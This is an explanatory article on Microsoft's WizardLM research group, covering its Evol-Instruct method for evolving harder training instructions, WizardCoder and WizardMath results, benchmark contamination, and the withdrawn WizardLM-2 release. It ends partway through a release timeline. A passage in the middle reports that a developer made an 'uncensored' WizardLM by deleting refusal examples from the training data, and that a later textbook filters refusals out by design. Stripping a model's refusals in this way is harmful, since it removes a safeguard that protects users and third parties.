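# Microsoft's WizardLM, the Evol-Instruct method and the withdrawn WizardLM-2 release

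## What is Evol-Instruct, and how does it make instructions harder?

WizardLM is the name of both a former Microsoft research group and the language models it published in 2023 and 2024 for anyone to download and run. The group built the models with its own method, Evol-Instruct, in which one language model rewrites simple instructions into harder ones and then answers them. A second, smaller model then trains on the instructions and answers. The first WizardLM model came out in April 2023. Two months later, *WizardCoder* (2023) adapted the method to programming. In April 2024 the group published WizardLM-2, but withdrew it within about a day.

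### Instruction tuning in the spring of 2023

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, may respond to a question with more questions, as many web pages do. To make it do what people ask, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. When each example pairs an instruction with a good response, this is called instruction tuning. The main difficulty is getting good examples. OpenAI hired people to write them for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and did not release the data.

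Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models that outside researchers could obtain, and two university teams soon found cheap ways to tune it. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and responses written by people. The team gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write similar pairs until they had 52,000. The data cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took three hours and cost less than $100.

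LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed on March 30, from a team at five universities. Its training data was about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. An OpenAI model had written nearly all the responses in both projects, but Alpaca's instructions were also written by a machine, while Vicuna's were typed by ordinary users. WizardLM set out to beat both. Beating Vicuna was the more interesting goal because it would suggest that a machine could write better training instructions than people do.

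### The group and its case against human instructions

Can Xu led the work. According to his web page, he had been in the Natural Language Processing Group of Microsoft's Software Technology Center in Asia since 2020, and had previously worked on the company's chatbot XiaoIce and at Microsoft Research Asia. Wiggers (2025), in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*, described the group as Beijing-based. Xu shared first authorship of the WizardLM paper with Qingfeng Sun and Kai Zheng. Another author, Jiazhan Feng, was an intern from Peking University.

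The senior author was Daxin Jiang, whom Microsoft had just made a vice president. According to Pandaily's *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business*, he led more than 400 scientists and engineers working on the search engine Bing. He soon left and, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, founded the Shanghai start-up StepFun that same year.

The paper has two versions. The preprint, *WizardLM* (2023), reports on a 7-billion-parameter model. The version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), uses the same method on a 13-billion-parameter model.

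Both versions open with the same two complaints about instructions written by people: paying annotators to write tens of thousands of them is slow and expensive, and the results are too easy. In the preprint, the group suggested that the instructions are easy because few annotators are experts, hard instructions take a lot of mental effort to write, and people tire. As evidence of this low difficulty, it cited ShareGPT, whose instructions averaged below 5 on a ten-point difficulty scale.

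That evidence fits the explanation only loosely, because the instructions on ShareGPT came from users who asked ChatGPT for whatever they needed and chose to share the answers, not from tired annotators. Their instructions may be easy because everyday needs are easy. If so, a training set full of hard instructions would be less like real use, whatever its other benefits. The scores do support the narrower point that the human instructions then available in bulk included few difficult ones.

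### One round of rewriting

Evol-Instruct starts with a dataset D(0) of N pairs, each with an instruction I and a response R. In each round, a language model turns every instruction I(t) in the current dataset D(t) into a new instruction I(t+1), then writes a response R(t+1) to it. The new pairs form D(t+1). M rounds produce M evolved datasets, D(1) to D(M), in addition to the original.

WizardLM started with Alpaca's whole dataset of 52,000 instructions (N = 52,000) and ran four rounds of evolution (M = 4). The only human-written examples behind the resulting data were the 175 used to create Alpaca. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud) rewrote the instructions and answered them.

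In each round, the group randomly drew one of six prompts for each instruction, with equal probability. Five are for in-depth evolving, which makes the given instruction harder. The sixth is for in-breadth evolving, which produces a different instruction altogether.

| Operation | What ChatGPT had to do | Limit on length |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more constraint or requirement | 10 to 20 added words |
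| Deepen | Increase the depth and breadth of what the instruction asks about | 10 to 20 added words |
| Make concrete | Replace general concepts with more specific ones | 10 to 20 added words |
| Add reasoning steps | If a little simple thinking would solve the problem, ask explicitly for several steps of reasoning | 10 to 20 added words |
| Complicate the input | Add data in a set format, such as XML, a database table or Python code | None |
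| In-breadth evolving | Write a brand-new, rarer instruction in the same domain | About as long as the original |

In every in-depth prompt, ChatGPT is asked to act as a "Prompt Rewriter" and make the instruction "a bit harder to handle" for well-known AI systems, including ChatGPT, while keeping it reasonable and within reach of a human reader. The modest wording and the cap on added words are meant to keep difficulty from rising too fast. Xu and colleagues wrote that extremely complex instructions would otherwise soon fill the dataset, and a model trained on it would cope worse with instructions unlike those it has seen. This is plausible, but they show no comparison with a faster increase in difficulty.

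The word limit does not apply to complicating the input, the one operation that needs worked examples in its prompt, and those examples are long. In one, a bare request for the result of a database query becomes a full question with a table of messages, the query the user has tried and the output the user wants. The full prompts in the conference version also use "more difficult" instead of "a bit harder". One draw in six could therefore produce a large jump.

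The code that the group made public may not have included this fifth in-depth operation. Argilla's software documentation, *evol_instruct*, quotes the group's repository and lists only the other four. A GitHub user, FoobarProtocol (2023), saved a copy of a script that the group has since removed, and it imports the same four plus the in-breadth prompt. Because the copy is second-hand, it is weak evidence of what the group ran for the paper.

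In-breadth evolving is meant to bring in new topics and skills, since harder versions of the same 52,000 tasks would still cover only the topics that Alpaca covered. The new instruction replaces the old one in later rounds, though the old one stays in the earlier dataset. With six equally likely operations, an instruction has a (5/6)^4, or about 48%, chance of getting through all four rounds without being replaced, provided that every rewrite succeeds. Failed replacements leave the old instruction in place, which raises the figure. With only the five operations in the saved script, it would be (4/5)^4, or about 41%. By the fourth round, then, roughly half of the instructions in the dataset have at least one in-breadth replacement in their history.

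### The seed "1+1=?" through four rounds

The group's example starts from the instruction "1+1=?". The table below shows one way it could evolve. The wording of round 1 comes from the paper, and the operation listed for it is based on the most likely reading of a diagram there. The wording of rounds 2 to 4 is illustrative and does not come from the group.

| Round | Operation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
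| Seed | | 1+1=? |
| 1 | Deepen | In what situation does 1+1 not equal to 2? |
| 2 | Make concrete | In which kinds of arithmetic used inside computers does 1+1 not equal 2? |
| 3 | Add constraints | In which kinds of arithmetic used inside computers does 1+1 not equal 2? Name two, and give an example of each that a child could check by hand. |
| 4 | Add reasoning steps | In which kinds of arithmetic used inside computers does 1+1 not equal 2? Name two, and give an example of each that a child could check by hand. Then work out 1+1+1 in each, step by step, and say whether the two results agree. |

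Each step is a small change, but the last instruction is much harder than the first. All five instructions go into the final dataset, each with its own response, so one trivial sum becomes five training examples of increasing difficulty.

If the first draw had been in-breadth evolving, the seed might have become "What is the speed of light in a vacuum?", another of the paper's examples, which shows how loosely "the same domain" could apply. The diagram then evolves that question into "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?" This looks harder, but it has no answer because sound does not travel through a vacuum. Another example asks for a proof that 1+1=2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture", which is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes and has no bearing on that proof. Whether ChatGPT wrote these or the group composed them for the diagram, they show a weakness of the approach.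 Making a question more complicated is easier than keeping it sensible, and telling the model in the prompt to keep it sensible does not ensure that it will.

### Answers, failures and the return to the pool

Once it had a new instruction, ChatGPT answered it, with the bare instruction as the entire prompt. The group then counted the rewrite as a failure in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT, on comparing the old instruction with the new one, judged that they had the same requirements and the same depth and breadth.
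- The response contained the word "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words.
- The response consisted only of punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").
- The new instruction had copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

These checks take little compute, and three of them don't need a model. But none of them tests whether the response is correct. If ChatGPT wrote a problem beyond its own ability and then answered it confidently and wrongly, the pair would pass all four. The question about sound in a vacuum would also pass, as long as the answer was long enough or did not apologize. This risk presumably grows with each round, since the aim is to write instructions that are harder for ChatGPT.

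Both versions of the paper describe a method in which the old instruction goes back into the pool unchanged after a failure and gets another chance in the next round. However, the experiments section of the *WizardLM* preprint describes the group discarding the failed rewrite and repeating the step immediately. The number of requests to ChatGPT fits the first account better. The group reports 52,000 instructions × 4 rounds × 3 requests, or 624,000 in total, where the three requests are presumably the rewrite, the response and the comparison of the old instruction with the new one. Immediate retries would have pushed the total above that.

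### From the pool to a trained model

After the fourth round, the group merged the seeds with all four evolved datasets and shuffled them so that easy and hard instructions appeared in random order during training. Five sets of 52,000 would make 260,000 pairs, but the paper gives about 250,000. The difference may be due to failures or rounding.

The group trained its main model on 70,000 of these pairs, drawn at random. It chose that number to match the size of Vicuna's dataset, so that any advantage would have to come from the kind of data and not the amount. It also had ChatGPT write new responses to Alpaca's original instructions, to replace those by text-davinci-003. If the draw was even, about a fifth of the sample would have been Alpaca's easy seed instructions in their original wording. In the preprint, the group fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the sample for three passes, which took 70 hours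 on eight graphics processors, and called the result WizardLM.

To test whether the instructions had become harder, Xu and colleagues sampled 600 of them and had ChatGPT, the stronger model GPT-4, and five human annotators rate their difficulty from 1 to 10.

| Instructions | Rated by ChatGPT | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 4.63 | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Alpaca seeds | 3.00 | 2.69 | 3.15 |
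| Round 1 | 5.48 | 4.68 | 5.51 |
| Round 2 | 6.35 | 4.90 | 5.86 |
| Round 3 | 6.84 | 5.37 | 6.49 |
| Round 4 | 7.08 | 5.54 | 6.82 |

The human ratings matter most here, because ChatGPT was in effect rating its own work. They are close to ChatGPT's ratings. On a separate set of 300 pairs, where the task was to pick the harder instruction, ChatGPT agreed with the human majority about as well as the humans agreed with one another. All the judges rated the evolved instructions harder than ShareGPT's after a single round, though GPT-4 rated them only slightly harder. That first round accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total rise in the human ratings.

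Judging by raters' impressions, Evol-Instruct does make instructions harder. But the scores measure how difficult an instruction looks, and an instruction with no sensible answer can look very difficult.

### The rule about "sorry"

The second of the four failure rules removes instructions that draw a short response containing "sorry", because such a response often means the model is struggling with the instruction. But in 2023 ChatGPT also usually gave a short apology when it declined a request it considered harmful or improper. The rule would therefore have removed many refusals as well, and a model trained on the remaining data would have seen fewer examples of declining. LLaMA, as a base model, had no prior training in refusal. This side effect is inferred from the wording of the rule, since Xu and colleagues don't discuss it or count what the rule removed.

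There is some evidence on how many apologies survived. Soon after the release, another developer produced an "uncensored" WizardLM by deleting every training example whose response contained certain phrases and retraining the model. Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* found in May 2023 that this had removed 15,026 of the 70,000 published examples, more than a fifth. That figure is a poor count of refusals, because the list of phrases included "respectful" and "my purpose" as well as "I'm sorry," and Willison quickly found examples that looked like accidental deletions. One was a request to find the most frequent digit in a text, but no text was attached, and ChatGPT replied that it was sorry and could not answer without one.

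That reply is well under 80 words and contains "sorry", so by the group's own rule it should not have been in the dataset. This may be because the rules apply only to rewritten instructions. As the paper describes it, Alpaca's seeds and their new ChatGPT responses were added to the final dataset unfiltered. The filter would also have missed longer refusals and those without the word "sorry".

A year later, researchers who wanted Evol-Instruct data without refusals still had to filter it themselves. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports using a filter that combined a safety check by ChatGPT with a search for phrases such as "as an AI". The "sorry" rule probably reduced the number of refusals in the data, but it did not eliminate them. It is unknown how much the rule made the finished model less likely to refuse, because finding out would require comparing models trained with and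 without it.

The rival models were not strong on safety either. Taori and colleagues wrote that Alpaca was not ready for general use because they had not designed adequate safety measures, and LMSYS said much the same of Vicuna. The WizardLM group warned in the *WizardLM* preprint, in a passage on broader impact, that Evol-Instruct could generate harmful instructions. The conference version has no such warning, and its paragraph on limitations covers only how the group tested the model. The method has no step in either version that screens new instructions for harm. The closest was the "sorry" rule, which dropped a harmful instruction only if ChatGPT had declined it briefly and with an apology.

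## How good were WizardLM and WizardCoder, and has the method held up?

Raters agreed that Evol-Instruct made instructions harder, but harder instructions are useful only if a model learns more from them. The group first tested this by comparing WizardLM with Vicuna, which was trained on the same amount of data, but with instructions from real users.

### The first comparison with ChatGPT

The group collected 218 test instructions covering 29 skills from sites such as GitHub, ShareGPT, Twitter and Reddit. Ten annotators ranked the answers of WizardLM, Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written which, and they could rank answers as equal. WizardLM, which then had 7 billion parameters, did better than Alpaca and Vicuna. Its results against ChatGPT depended on how hard the instructions were.

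| Instructions | WizardLM better | ChatGPT better |
|---|---|---|
| All 218 | 28.0% | 40.8% |
| Difficulty 8 or more out of 10 | 42.9% | 35.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the abstract of its April 2023 preprint, the group highlighted the second row, in which people preferred a small model to ChatGPT on the hardest instructions, even though ChatGPT had written all of the small model's training answers. The evidence for such a remarkable result is thin, because even if all 218 instructions had been that hard, a gap of 7.9 percentage points would be only 17 instructions, and the hard subset was smaller.

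GPT-4, used as a second judge, disagreed and put ChatGPT ahead on the hard instructions too. It rated WizardLM at 78% of ChatGPT's level on average, with code, mathematics and reasoning the weakest skills. The group explained the disagreement by saying that its annotators liked tidy, lively formatting and that, when two answers were otherwise about equally good, they gave extra credit for code and mathematics that worked. The first reason weakens the claim, since formatting has little to do with skill at hard problems. The second is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's low ratings for WizardLM's code and mathematics.

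The group also built the test set itself and deliberately included more difficult instructions than existing test sets had. Such a test suits a model trained on difficult instructions, so a win on it needs support from tests that other people built.

In the *WizardLM* abstract published at ICLR 2024, the group dropped the claim about ChatGPT and named only Alpaca and Vicuna as models that WizardLM beats. By then WizardLM had 13 billion parameters, but GPT-4 still scored it at 89.1 on the 218 instructions, against 100 for ChatGPT.

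### Results on public benchmarks

The conference version of *WizardLM* adds eight public benchmarks to the group's own test. The table gives the average across all nine tests and three individual scores: HumanEval (short programming problems), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AlpacaEval (general instructions, with GPT-4 as judge). All models except ChatGPT are versions of LLaMA 13B.

| Model | Average | HumanEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
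|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, retrained | 43.44 | 9.2 | 8.35 | 33.25 |
| Vicuna | 54.60 | 12.5 | 24.34 | 70.43 |
| WizardLM | 58.96 | 24.0 | 37.15 | 75.31 |
| WizardLM, evolved by Llama 2 70B | 56.27 | 19.5 | 33.83 | 70.47 |
| WizardLM, evolved from ShareGPT | 61.87 | 25.0 | 31.46 | 86.32 |
| ChatGPT | 76.15 | 48.1 | 80.8 | 89.37 |

WizardLM beat Vicuna on average, but more than half of its lead came from HumanEval and GSM8K. The two were close on the tests of general conversation, and Vicuna did better on TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods. WizardLM also beat Baize and CAMEL, which were trained on other kinds of machine-written conversation and averaged about 51.

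The last WizardLM row counts against the group's case against human instructions. The average score rose by almost 3 points when the group used ShareGPT's real conversations as the seed instructions instead of Alpaca's machine-written ones. GSM8K was an exception, which the group attributed to ShareGPT having fewer mathematical instructions (4.3%, against 11.8% in Alpaca). Evol-Instruct seems to work better for extending human instructions than for replacing them.

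### WizardCoder

Programming is a good subject for testing the method, because running the code shows whether an answer works. The seed instructions for *WizardCoder* were the roughly 20,000 in Code Alpaca, a dataset of programming tasks that an OpenAI model had written. ChatGPT made each task "a bit" more difficult in one of five ways:

- add a requirement, in about ten words
- replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one
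- add steps of reasoning
- include a piece of faulty code as a misleading reference
- demand a solution that uses less time or memory (the prompt asks for this only rarely)

WizardCoder does not use in-breadth evolving, though topics could drift anyway. In one of the group's examples, a Java class that stores students and their courses became a library lending system by the third round. The group planned to stop evolving when scores on a separate set of problems fell. Scores peaked after three rounds, which gave about 78,000 examples including the seeds.

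WizardCoder's first base model was StarCoder, an open code model with 15 billion parameters. A 34-billion-parameter version, built on Meta's CodeLlama-Python, followed in August 2023. The scores below are pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves on its first attempt, as judged by running tests.

| Benchmark | StarCoder 15B | WizardCoder 15B | CodeLlama-Python 34B | WizardCoder 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
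| HumanEval (164 problems) | 33.6 | 57.3 | 53.7 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval+ (same problems, about 80 times as many tests) | – | 52.4 | – | 64.6 |
| MBPP (500 basic Python problems) | 43.6 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 61.2 |
| DS-1000 (1,000 data-science tasks, completing code) | 26.0 | 29.2 | – | – |

The HumanEval+ scores come from a single attempt at each problem. On the same basis, the two WizardCoder models score 59.8 and 73.2 on the original HumanEval, so the extra tests in HumanEval+ exposed roughly a dozen faulty solutions from each model.

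WizardCoder 15B beat StarCoder by almost 24 points on HumanEval, but by only 8 on MBPP and 3 on DS-1000 (7 on the DS-1000 tasks that involve inserting code). It did worse than StarCoder on DS-1000 tasks that use the machine-learning library scikit-learn. HumanEval's short, self-contained exercises are closer to the training data than real data-science work is, so the gain there probably overstates how much the model had improved as a programmer.

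### The claim to have beaten GPT-4

On August 26, 2023, the group released the 34B model and announced that it had surpassed GPT-4 on HumanEval, by 73.2% to 67.0%. The GPT-4 score came from OpenAI's report of March 15. The group had since tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and got 82.0%, which it disclosed in a note. A later table on the group's *WizardCoder* model page lists GPT-4 at 88.4% as of May 2023.

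The same announcement also compared WizardCoder with ChatGPT, but used ChatGPT's August score of 72.5% instead of its March score of 48.1%. WizardCoder easily beat both ChatGPT and GPT-4 on their March scores, but on their August scores it beat ChatGPT by about one problem out of 164 and lost to GPT-4 by about 14.

The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark* also reported that the start-up Phind's versions of Meta's models had scored 67.6% and 69.5%, and compared these scores with the same 67%. WizardCoder was a very strong open model for its time, roughly level with the version of ChatGPT used to train it. Its developers wrote in the conference version of their paper that it was still "significantly behind" GPT-4.

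The group also applied the method to mathematics in *WizardMath* (2023). GPT-4 rewrote problems to be easier as well as harder, and the group trained two more models to score the quality of each new problem and the correctness of each step in a solution. The 70-billion-parameter WizardMath solved 81.6% of GSM8K problems in its first release and 92.8% in the later version of the paper.

### Test problems in the training data

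A high score can also mean that test problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that Code Alpaca contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems, about 21 of the 164. When they trained CodeLlama 13B on a reworded copy of the whole test, its score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, and the usual search for matching strings of text did not detect the copying. This extreme case shows that contamination can greatly inflate a score, but not whether it inflated WizardCoder's.

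Evolving could make a copied test problem harder to spot, since adding one constraint changes its wording but hardly changes its solution. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) count such pairs as "nearly identical" in *TRACER*. They compared three training sets, including an evolved version of Code Alpaca, with three benchmarks. Of 540 similar-looking pairs they labelled by hand, 29 were the same problem and 108 were nearly identical. They chose the pairs for their similarity and pooled all three training sets, so these counts don't give a contamination rate for evolved data.

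The group did describe a filter for WizardCoder's training data. A program retrieved the five training examples closest to each test problem, GPT-4 decided whether any of them matched, and the group removed the matches. This is close to what Yang and colleagues recommend. But the filter used gte-large, a text-comparison model that its developers described in August 2023, two months after the group had released the 15B model. The paper also reports the same HumanEval score for that model, 57.3%, as the June announcement. The original 15B model was therefore probably trained without this filter.

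StarCoder had a similar problem. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found matches for the solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval's problems in the training data of StarCoderBase, StarCoder's immediate predecessor. Excluding those problems lowered StarCoderBase's score from 30.5% to 22.6%.

All this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the value of evolving the instructions. Any leaked problems in Code Alpaca were there before ChatGPT rewrote anything, and a model trained on those seeds alone scored 45.7% on HumanEval, while one trained only on the first evolved round, with slightly fewer examples, scored 56.1%. The group also had GPT-4 rate how similar the test problems were to their closest training examples, and the ratings stayed low and did not rise in later rounds.

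### Harder instructions or a stronger model's answers?

The remaining gains have two main explanations. The group's own is that models learn more from harder instructions. The other is that ChatGPT wrote the answers, and a weaker model may improve by copying a stronger one, whatever the instructions are. An experiment can separate the two by changing the instructions while the same model writes the answers, or by keeping the instructions and changing the model.

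The retrained Alpaca in the conference version of *WizardLM* is the simplest such test. The group expanded Alpaca's data to 70,000 simple instructions and had ChatGPT answer them, so that Alpaca and WizardLM had the same base model, number of examples and teacher. WizardLM still averaged 15.5 points higher, and 13 points higher when the base model was Mistral 7B. Imitating ChatGPT is therefore not enough to produce WizardLM's results. But some of the gap may come from answer length, since harder instructions tend to draw longer answers, which give a model more of ChatGPT's text to copy.

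To control for length, *WizardCoder* compares models trained on equal amounts of text, about 2.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The model trained on the first round of evolved data scored 51.8% on HumanEval, compared with 44.5% for the model trained on the seed data. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had rewritten the answers in the seed data. If it had not, part of the gap could come from better answers in the evolved data.

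The group also changed the teacher. The HumanEval scores below are for models trained on data from three different ones.

| Model that evolved the data | StarCoder 15B | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.2 | 73.8 |
| ChatGPT | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 55.5 | 70.1 |

GPT-4 was a far better programmer than ChatGPT, yet its data helped only slightly more. The bottom right score is the best evidence against pure imitation, because teacher and student were versions of the same model and the student still rose from 53.7% to 70.1%. That evidence isn't perfectly clean, because CodeLlama's answers were poor at first and the group fine-tuned it on Code Alpaca before using its answers, which indirectly brought in some of OpenAI's work. The Llama 2 row in the earlier table is also evidence against pure imitation, since data evolved by that weaker model beat simple instructions with ChatGPT's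 answers by almost 13 points.

*Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, December 2024) provided independent evidence that the instructions matter, not only the answers. Small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) and large ones (70 or 72 billion) evolved the same seed instructions, and a single separate model answered all of them, so any difference in results should come from the instructions. In most comparisons the small models' instructions gave better results, though many of the gaps were small. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 48.2% on HumanEval with instructions from the small Llama model and 43.9% with those from the large one. Hui and colleagues attribute this to large models choosing more predictable words, which makes their rewrites less varied and less difficult.

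Together, these experiments suggest that evolved data beats simple machine-written data mainly because its instructions are harder. Imitation still matters, since nearly half of WizardCoder's gain over StarCoder appeared after training on the unevolved seed data alone. Imitation also passes on the teacher's mistakes, and the group acknowledged in *WizardMath* that WizardLM and WizardCoder were prone to learning false information this way.

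### The limits of difficulty

Training on harder instructions does not always improve a model. In the *WizardLM* experiments, average scores rose with each of the four rounds. But when the group trained WizardCoder on one round at a time, the first round gave the best HumanEval score (56.1%) and the fourth gave the worst of the evolved rounds (51.2%). Hui and colleagues found that when a small model evolved Alpaca's instructions, nearly 70% were "very hard" by the third round, and models trained on that round's data got worse at following instructions and writing code. These results support the group's untested warning about extremely complex instructions.

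The rewriting rules are another limitation, because someone has to design new ones for each subject. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a model to design them. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts with a general prompt under which GPT-4 lists ways to make an instruction more complex, plans a rewrite, carries it out and reviews it. GPT-4 also checks trial rewrites for problems, such as instructions that have not become harder, and proposes several revised prompts. The method keeps the prompt with the fewest failed rewrites and repeats the cycle until failures stop falling. Developing the prompt takes about 2,000 instructions, and the final version is then used to rewrite the whole dataset.

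On HumanEval, Auto Evol-Instruct beat the seed data by 5.4 points with a strong 33-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-Coder, while the hand-written rules brought only a slight improvement. Some of the other differences were small. In one comparison, the general starting prompt beat the hand-written rules on HumanEval by 62.2% to 61.0%, a difference of two problems. Can Xu co-wrote the Auto Evol-Instruct paper, so these results come from the original group improving its own method, not from an outside check.

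### The method in 2026

Researchers still build on Evol-Instruct, but a common complaint is that it doesn't check the answers. *AutoCoder* (2024) argues that evolved coding data can be only about as accurate as the model that answers the questions, so it adds unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. *EvolveScaler* (2026) contrasts WizardLM and similar projects with data for which a program recomputes every answer. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) credits Evol-Instruct with helping to show that cheap synthetic data works, but objects that it has no link to the specifications of real software. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) argues that rewriting by loose verbal rules gives no systematic way to combine skills or set difficulty.

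The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches Evol-Instruct as a standard way to make training data, but changes the failure rules. It adds a rule that an evolved instruction must not be shorter than the original. It also says an evolved instruction must not contain "I'm sorry" or similar refusals, so removing refusals, which was a side effect of the group's "sorry" rule, is now part of the method's design.

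## What happened to WizardLM-2 in April 2024?

By 2024 the group wanted AI systems to do nearly all of a base model's further training, not only write the instructions and answers for it. It announced the result, WizardLM-2, on Monday, April 15. Within about a day the models had disappeared from Microsoft's pages, but copies had already begun to spread.

### Three models, two of them published

The group announced WizardLM-2 in three sizes on X and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The largest, 8x22B, has 141 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains parallel blocks and uses only some of them for each piece of text.

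Microsoft's pages for the models went offline, but users saved the model cards, the descriptions that accompany the weights. Hugging Face still has the card for the 8x22B model, on a user's page, and one for the 7B model. The base model and license given below for the 70B model come from DataLearner's catalog entry *WizardLM-2-70B*.

| Model | Base model | License | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral | Apache 2.0 | Published |
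| WizardLM-2 70B | Llama 2 70B, from Meta | Llama 2 Community | Promised for the following days |
| WizardLM-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | Published |

The 70B model probably never reached the public. Another catalog, LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 70B*, gives the status of its weights as "unknown".

### The training system

The group called its method a "fully AI powered synthetic training system". It argued, in the announcement on Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page, that training was using up the supply of human text and that data and supervision from AI would be "the sole path towards more powerful AI".

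The model card leaves the details to a release post, since deleted. Anakin AI's *WizardLM 2*, a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, covers the main steps. The group first analyzed its source data and changed the proportions of different kinds, because the best mix for training may differ from what people naturally write. It then split the data into parts and trained on one part at a time, in three steps:

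1. In the "Evol Lab", Evol-Instruct and a companion method for responses, Evol-Answer, produced harder and more varied training pairs.
2. In "AI Align AI", WizardLM and several other models, both open and proprietary, held simulated chats, judged the quality of answers and suggested improvements. WizardLM also generated new training data by itself.
3. The model trained on the resulting answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, with scoring models for instructions and for steps of reasoning like those in WizardMath.

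In a later post on Hugging Face, the group wrote that its evolved data had also expanded to "dozens of domains" with Auto Evol-Instruct, the version in which a model designs the rewriting rules.

In July 2024, three months after the withdrawal, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) described in full a technique that closely resembles the second step. In their paper, *Arena Learning*, they called it pivotal to the success of WizardLM-2. The technique is named after Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, but in Arena Learning a model votes instead of people.

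The model in training, WizardLM-β, and several other strong models answer the same instructions. A judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, scores each answer from 1 to 10. It scores every pair twice, once in each order, because AI judges can favor an answer for its position. When WizardLM-β loses, the winning answer becomes a training example. Later stages train on pairs of winning and losing answers, and the improved model then repeats the process.

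Luo and colleagues also used the judge's scores to select training data. Keeping only examples with a gap of at least 3 points cut the first round of training from 30,000 examples to 14,600. The 7B model's rating still rose from 1047 to 1117 on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. The model apparently learned more from clear defeats than from a larger set that included narrow ones.

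The paper can't be an exact record of how the group trained WizardLM-2, because it uses Llama 3, which was not out yet. AI News' *Lilian Weng on Video Diffusion* (2024), a digest covering April 15 and 16, listed Llama 3 news as coming soon. WizardLM-2 was also one of the rivals for the larger WizardLM-β. The process used some human data, at least for WizardLM-β, which began with 10,000 ShareGPT conversations.

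### The group's claims and later scores

The group tested human preferences on a collection of difficult real-world instructions, including writing, coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks, and compared how often each model won or lost, leaving out ties. By its account, the 8x22B model was "just slightly falling behind" GPT-4-1106-preview, OpenAI's model of November 2023, and was much stronger than the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It rated the 7B model about level with Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which is more than four times as large.

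The group had built the test itself, as it had for the first WizardLM. The model card's text doesn't give the number of instructions or judges, so it is hard to tell how much a "slight" difference means.

Luo and colleagues later found the same order with an AI judge. On their own set of 2,000 test conversations, the 8x22B model scored 1361 and GPT-4-1106-preview scored 1374, which means GPT-4 would win about 52% of the time. But they had no Chatbot Arena rating for WizardLM-2, so the claim about human preferences still lacked an outside check.

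The table uses public benchmarks to compare WizardLM-2 with Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, which Mistral made from the same base model. It also includes the 8x22B version of WizardLM-β because Luo and colleagues give no scores for WizardLM-2 on the tests in the last row.

| Test | WizardLM-2 | WizardLM-β | Mixtral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (AI judge) | 69.6 | 64.3 | 36.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (AI judge) | 51.3 | 48.9 | 30.9 |
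| Average of ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA (fixed answers) | – | 73.7 | 76.9 |

The group's models did far better than Mistral's when an AI judged the answers, but WizardLM-β did worse than Mistral's model on all four tests with fixed answers. A model trained on an AI judge's preferences has an advantage on tests with AI judges, so the first two rows probably overstate how much more capable the group's models were. They may still have been more pleasant to talk to, which tests of knowledge don't measure.

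The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, later tested WizardLM-2 8x22B using a user's copy. According to the card on Hugging Face, it averaged 32.6 across six tests, with 40.0 on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and 22.3 on hard mathematics problems. Another of the tests, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The model scored 52.7 on it, which is weak for a series designed to follow complex instructions.

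### The release and the removal

Sources disagree about the release date. The model cards give it as April 15, a Monday. The Information, which broke the story of the withdrawal, put the release on Tuesday, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

The links in the group's Hugging Face announcement contain ID numbers that encode the time of creation, and these show that the group posted on X at 15:47 UTC on Monday. That was 23:47 in Beijing, so almost all of the models' time online fell on Tuesday there, which may explain The Information's date.

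| Time (UTC) | Time in Beijing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 14:57 | Monday, 22:57 | Someone creates a collection for the models under Microsoft's Hugging Face account |
| April 15, 15:47 | Monday, 23:47 | The group announces WizardLM-2 on X |
| April 15, 22:12 | Tuesday, 06:12 | The Internet Archive saves a copy of the release post |
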